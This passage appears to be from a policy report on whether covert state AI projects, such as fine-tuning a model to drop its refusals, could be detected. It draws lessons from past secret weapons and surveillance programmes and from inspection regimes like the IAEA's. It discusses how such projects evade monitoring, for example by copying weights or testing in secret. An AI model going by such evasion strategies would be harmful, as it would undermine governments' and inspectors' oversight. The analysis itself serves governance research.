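He admits the job will get harder. Cameras, cheap drones and software that searches years of recorded movements will make it easier to catch a spy meeting a source. Fabricators will be able to use AI to invent a career, documents and a steady supply of plausible secrets. Agencies may therefore need longer to decide whether to believe a genuine engineer, whose warning is useful only if it comes early.

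Mulligan writes that many people who work on AI have doubts about it, and that recruiters could appeal to those doubts as well as offer money. This may help a rival get someone inside a large national laboratory. But his argument is about how valuable a source would be, and he concedes that human spying will yield less overall if fewer people have access to secrets. A rival that wanted a source among the 20 people who alter a model would probably have to recruit one of them before the job began.

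## How past secret state programmes were found, and what followed

Most secret programmes that were later discovered lasted for years, and some employed thousands of people. The six described here are documented well enough to show who discovered them, how, and how long it took. Intelligence agencies often knew long before the public did, so most cases have two dates of discovery.

### Soviet biological weapons

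The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce, test or transfer biological weapons, but it created no inspectors. States signed it in April 1972 and it took effect in March 1975, according to a presentation by CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland.

According to the National Security Archive, an American group that publishes declassified documents, the Soviet Union built a huge research organisation called Biopreparat from the mid-1970s and claimed it did civilian work. This claim was hard to disprove because civilian laboratories also study dangerous germs. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, while the United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory but could not prove it.

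Proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, who defected to Britain in October 1989. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), he said that for a long time he had not known his work broke the Biological Weapons Convention. If a director did not know, his technicians probably didn't either.

Britain quietly told the United States what it had learned. President George H. W. Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that December but did not mention it. When the two governments later protested, Soviet leaders rebuffed them while debating the cover-up among themselves, according to History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010).

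The public learned the truth in 1992, when Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered an end to it. A 2012 history, quoted in the online encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program*, concludes that officials did not obey him. Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its laboratories, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and other states imposed no serious penalty.

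Much about the Soviet biological weapons programme is still unclear. Historians of the programme learned far more from interviews with former scientists than from declassified records, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They also criticise an American deception campaign of the late 1960s, which falsely implied that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. The campaign may have strengthened Soviet leaders' belief that the Americans were cheating too.

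### Iraq's nuclear programme

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Iraq had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). After Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981, Iraq began enriching uranium in secret. Enrichment increases the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Iraq mainly did this by separating the uranium with large electromagnets, an old method that foreign governments were not looking for.

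Some of this work took place in buildings next to those the inspectors visited (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The inspectors were there to check the nuclear material Iraq had declared, not to search for material it had hidden.

Other governments knew about some of Iraq's suspicious purchases but missed the scale of its uranium enrichment until Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The UN Security Council then gave inspectors far stronger powers. A defector described the magnets used for enrichment, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks taking the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment in July.

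Inspectors dismantled the programme, and UN sanctions lasted until 2003. The IAEA also drew up the Additional Protocol, which lets its inspectors visit and take samples at many more places, but only in states that accept it.

A decade later, the American and British governments made the opposite mistake when they claimed that Iraq had revived its weapons programmes. Inspectors in Iraq had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and after the 2003 invasion, American search teams found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme.

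### South Africa's bomb

South Africa did not join the NPT until 1991, so building a bomb did not violate that treaty. Its government approved work on a nuclear explosive in 1974 but said its nuclear research was peaceful. It enriched uranium at a plant near Pretoria that inspectors could not enter.

In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a South African nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet government told the United States, whose own satellites confirmed the finding. South Africa abandoned the site under pressure from several governments but kept working on the bomb. It had its first device by 1979 and six by the end of the 1980s.

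President F. W. de Klerk then closed the programme. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined the NPT, but de Klerk only told the public about the weapons in March 1993. South Africa faced no new penalty, and the IAEA learned a good deal from its cooperation about how to check that a state has no hidden nuclear sites.

### Syria's Al Kibar reactor

Syria had also joined the NPT and accepted inspections. In about 2001 it started building a reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. It hid the reactor's shape behind extra walls and a false roof, and the site had no obvious power lines or cooling towers. American analysts had noticed the building on satellite images but did not know what it was for.

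In early 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside a reactor building in Syria. Israel bombed the building that September, before the reactor had started operating. Neither country said publicly what the building had been, and the United States released its evidence only in April 2008. Syria cleared the site and denied that it had held a reactor. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. Its board referred Syria, where a civil war had by then begun, to the Security Council, which took no action.

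### Iran's Natanz and Fordow plants

Iran, another NPT member, had worked secretly on enrichment since 1985. In about 2000 it began building a large plant at Natanz, partly underground. An Iranian opposition group in exile revealed the site in August 2002, though American intelligence was probably already watching it.

Building Natanz in secret was not clearly illegal, because Iran's inspection agreement at the time required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But Iran did break the rules by secretly importing uranium and using some of it to test centrifuges, the machines that enrich it.

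Iran began building a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, in about 2006. American, British and French intelligence agencies knew about it before the public did. Iran told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, apparently because it had learned that the agencies knew. The leaders of the three countries announced the discovery a few days later.

The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran from 2006, and a 2015 agreement eased them in return for limits on uranium enrichment. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then enriched far more uranium. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow.

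### The NSA's telephone records

In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records covered who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. From 2006 a secret court approved the collection under a law that let the government demand records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The court forbade phone companies to reveal its orders.

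*USA Today* reported the collection in May 2006, citing unnamed sources. The government did not confirm the story, and some of the companies disputed it. Some members of Congress knew about the programme. Senator Ron Wyden warned publicly that the government had secretly reinterpreted the law, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying how. In 2009 the secret court learned that the agency had been breaking the court's limits on searching the records. The court secretly tightened its supervision and let the collection continue.

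In June 2013 newspapers published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden had leaked. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorise the programme, and Congress ended bulk collection the same year. Prosecutors charged Snowden, who fled to Russia, but none of the officials who had run the programme.

### How long discovery took

The table gives Iran's two plants separately. "Outside knowledge" means the first credible evidence known to have reached a foreign government or the press. The figures in brackets are years since the programme began. Many dates are approximate.

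| Programme | Start | First credible outside knowledge | Public exposure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 1989 (14 years) | 1992 (17 years) | Russia ordered an end to it, with no serious penalty |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | 1982 | 1991 (9 years) | 1991 (9 years) | Inspectors dismantled it and the IAEA gained new powers |
| South Africa's bomb | 1974 | 1977 (3 years) | 1993 (19 years) | South Africa dismantled it voluntarily |
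| Al Kibar | 2001 | 2007 (6 years) | 2008 (7 years) | Israel bombed it |
| Natanz | 2000 | 2002 or earlier (2 years at most) | 2002 (2 years) | Sanctions, a temporary agreement, later bombing |
| Fordow | 2006 | Before the announcement in 2009 (less than 3 years) | 2009 (3 years) | More sanctions, the same agreement, later bombing |
| NSA phone records | 2001 | 2006 (5 years) | 2013 (12 years) | A court ruled against it and Congress ended it |

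The median time from the start of a programme to the first outside knowledge of it is five years, and the median time to public exposure is nine. Both figures depend on which date is counted as the start. Natanz seems to have been detected quickly if we count from the start of construction, but Iran's secret enrichment work was 17 years old by then.

Other governments discovered only some of these programmes in time to stop them. Iraq had no bomb when its programme was discovered, the Syrian reactor had never run, and neither Iranian plant had begun enriching uranium. Satellites found South Africa's test site two years before its first bomb, but the government built the bomb anyway. The Soviet Union had been working on germ weapons for well over a decade before Pasechnik defected, and the NSA had from the start the phone records it wanted.

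The programmes that other governments caught in time were all nuclear and needed large plants that took years to build. A ministry that already has a model is closer to the NSA's position, because it can begin using it within weeks.

### Which channels worked

Human sources were decisive in the Soviet and NSA cases, and a defector helped inspectors find Iraq's magnets. Satellites found South Africa's test site because it was a large construction in an empty desert. Al Kibar was also large, but analysts could not identify it until Israel obtained pictures from inside. Intelligence agencies have not said how they found Fordow. The public learned about Natanz from exiles, who may have got the information from someone else.

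Routine inspections did not reveal any of these programmes first, partly because few inspectors had the right to look. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, South Africa's enrichment plant was closed to inspectors, and the inspection agreements with Iraq, Syria and Iran mainly covered declared material.

Baker gives four reasons, suggested by experts, why governments had accepted such limited inspections. Negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants. They thought most states could not produce nuclear material without outside help. Giving inspectors wider access seemed politically impossible, and no good method existed for finding hidden sites.

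In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea had separated more plutonium, one of the two main materials for a bomb, than it had declared. Diplomacy failed, and North Korea later left the NPT and built nuclear weapons. Inspectors were also useful after others had raised the alarm. Intelligence agencies seldom reveal their methods, which gives other governments good reason to doubt their claims, so an IAEA finding carries more weight.

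The Additional Protocol should make hidden sites easier to find, but Baker calls it "nearly untested" in this role. No state is known to have tried to build a secret plant for making nuclear material while applying the protocol. The IAEA has used its extra powers in Iran, where inspectors followed up tips about three undeclared places, took samples and found processed uranium at all of them. But inspectors can take years to reach a conclusion. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with the protocol had undeclared nuclear activities.

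The NSA case is the most discouraging for domestic oversight. The judges and legislators responsible for overseeing the programme already knew about it. Some of them approved it, and the others could not legally describe it in public. The public could not debate the programme properly until Snowden broke the law to disclose it. A government that built an unrestricted model could likewise inform a secret court and a few legislators while outsiders learned nothing.

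### The programmes nobody found

The table cannot give a detection rate because, as Hagen said of leaks, nobody can count the secrets that never came out. It would list the same six programmes whether they were 60% of all those that existed or 10%.

Recent programmes are also underrepresented, as none in the table began after 2006. If a state started one in 2015 and kept it from the public for as long as the Soviet Union did, it would not become known until 2032. The average delay among known cases is therefore probably shorter than the true average.

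Baker acknowledges the problem but gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes have stayed secret. A government that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to let others know about it. New leaders may also reveal what their predecessors hid, as happened in South Africa. Of the ten states widely thought to have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it.

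The first reason hardly applies to an unrestricted AI model. A ministry that uses one to search its citizens' messages has nothing to gain from announcing it, and an army may want its enemies to underestimate its abilities. A new leader might still reveal the model, especially after a revolution, but could also decide to keep using it.

By one count that Baker cites, seven non-nuclear states pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the NPT, and none acquired them before leaving it. That is an impressive record for the treaty as a whole, but some of the seven gave up for other reasons, and the count leaves out any attempts that remain unknown.

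### Are chips like uranium?

Nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because a state can't make a bomb without one of them and both are hard to produce. Baker argues that advanced AI chips could play a similar role for large training runs. Chips and nuclear material both have peaceful uses, and governments and companies each own some of both. Inspectors can count both and compare the totals with what a state has declared.

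IAEA inspectors make quick, rough checks of many containers to find large thefts from a few of them, and precisely measure a random sample to find small thefts from many. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion. Inspectors could sample chips in a similar way.

Baker then considers the objections that governments would probably raise. They might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. They might fear spying, but American and Russian inspectors have counted the warheads on each other's missiles while soft covers hid the design. Rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI chips would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.

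Baker's conclusion depends on engineers first developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. It also depends on governments starting a limited inspection system that they can expand later, because every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one.

Chips have one advantage over uranium, since far fewer companies can make the most advanced ones than can mine and process uranium. But several differences make AI harder to monitor, especially after a model exists:

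- **Copying.** The IAEA estimates that a bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so ten bombs take about 250 kilograms. A state that has trained one model can make ten copies of its weights for almost nothing.
- **Residue.** Enrichment scatters tiny particles that inspectors may find years later. Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI. If a ministry deletes a model and its records, the chips that ran it look the same as before.
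- **Testing.** An international network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. An army can test a model without anyone outside the building noticing.
- **Time.** The IAEA generally inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a bomb. A ministry may be able to fine-tune a model in a week, so by the same reasoning inspectors would have to come at least weekly.

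Even with nuclear weapons, the last step of a programme is hard to detect. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that a state can assemble a bomb in a small laboratory. Monitors therefore watch for the uranium or plutonium, which takes much longer to produce. Fine-tuning a model to drop its refusals resembles assembling the bomb, and training the original model resembles producing the uranium.

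The comparison fails here for a state that already has a capable model. Anyone can download a trained model, unlike enriched uranium, and a state can also train one lawfully and alter it later. Allison and Herzog describe a similar nuclear strategy called "hedging", in which a state builds up its abilities through a legal civilian programme and postpones the decision to make a bomb. Any state with a good national language model has already done most of what hedging requires, whether it meant to or not.

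Baker's case is therefore strong for the training it covers, which uses thousands of specialised chips. For smaller jobs, the Soviet laboratories are a closer comparison than a uranium plant, because germs can multiply, a small supply can be enough to start again, and a laboratory can do both permitted and forbidden research. The Soviet Union kept its much larger programme going for 14 years before other governments had good evidence of it.

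Nuclear inspections also improved because governments learned from a failure. The current IAEA director, Rafael Grossi, has said that "what Chernobyl was to safety, Iraq was to safeguards". But governments learned how badly inspections had failed in Iraq only because it had lost a war. If an AI oversight regime missed a small covert project, governments might never find out, and would then have no reason to change the regime.

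### Iran's missing uranium

Monitoring can also collapse after inspectors have found the sites and counted the material. Shortly before the attacks of June 2025, Grossi said the IAEA could not confirm that Iran's nuclear programme was entirely peaceful until Iran resolved the agency's outstanding questions, according to UN News (2025). But inspectors knew how much enriched uranium Iran had declared, including 440 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, according to the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS. A bomb needs about 90%. At 60%, this stock would contain 264 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriched it further.

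Inspectors have not been able to check it since the attacks. Iran let them into each of its undamaged facilities at least once by February 2026, but told the IAEA that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to PBS News. A second war began on 28 February. In September, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that inspectors had been unable to visit any declared facility since June. The four countries also said, in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that Iran had not told inspectors exactly where its newest declared enrichment plant was.

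That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September, but no other site, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In a report on 13 November, the IAEA said it still could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material.

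Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand access to the bombed sites unless it condemned the attacks. He also said Iran had built underground to protect its facilities, not to hide them (Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). A state hiding a bomb programme would give the same explanation, though Iran has good reason to expect more bombing.

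The attacks damaged Iran's enrichment plants but left outsiders knowing less about its uranium. Similarly, a government that sabotaged a rival's AI project might destroy the data centre it knew about but lose any chance to inspect the next one.

### How AI could help hide a bomb

AI may also make nuclear programmes harder to find, because it could do some of the work of weapons specialists and help a state make parts it would otherwise have to import. But it could also help monitors search satellite images and trade records. Allison and Herzog built a simple model of this race between states and monitors, which they stress is a way to compare policies, not a forecast.

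The model gives states a score for their ability to hide a programme, which starts at 20, and gives monitors a score for their ability to detect one, which starts at 50. If the gap is the hiding score minus the detection score, the chance of detecting a programme is

P = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

Monitors have a 98% chance of detection when they are ten points ahead, 55% when the scores are equal, and 12% when the state is ten points ahead. A fairly small change in technology can therefore take detection from almost certain to unlikely.

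Allison and Herzog assume that states start secret weapons programmes at an average rate of one every 20 years, and they vary how quickly the tools for hiding improve. Detection usually improves in occasional jumps, often after a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's programme, so their baseline scenario includes only two modest improvements in detection over ten years. In another scenario, governments invest early and heavily in detection. They also test what happens if more states are tempted to start secret programmes once hiding becomes easy.

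The table gives the chance that at least one programme goes undetected within ten years.

| How fast hiding tools double at first | Modest improvements in detection | Heavy investment in detection | Modest improvements, more states tempted | Heavy investment, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 years | 16% | Less than 1% | 16% | Less than 1% |
| Every 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
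| Every 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Most of these numbers come from the assumptions. In the slowest case, hiding overtakes detection after about six years, and almost all the risk comes after that. Allison and Herzog chose many of the starting values for plausibility rather than from historical data.

The assumption of one attempt every 20 years rests partly on the four serious secret nuclear efforts uncovered since 1991, two of which began before then. That count omits any programmes that were never discovered. If half of all attempts had escaped notice, the true rate would be twice as high, and the 16% in the first row would become about 29%.

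The comparison between policies is more useful than the percentages. Better detection helps a lot if AI progress is slow, but makes little difference in the fastest case unless easy hiding also tempts more states to try. For the fastest case, Allison and Herzog recommend controlling access to the AI models themselves and giving states fewer reasons to want nuclear weapons. They count AI systems without robust guardrails among the threats to non-proliferation. But access controls would not stop a state that had secretly built its own unrestricted model. Such a state could use the model to plan a nuclear programme with fewer scientists who might defect.
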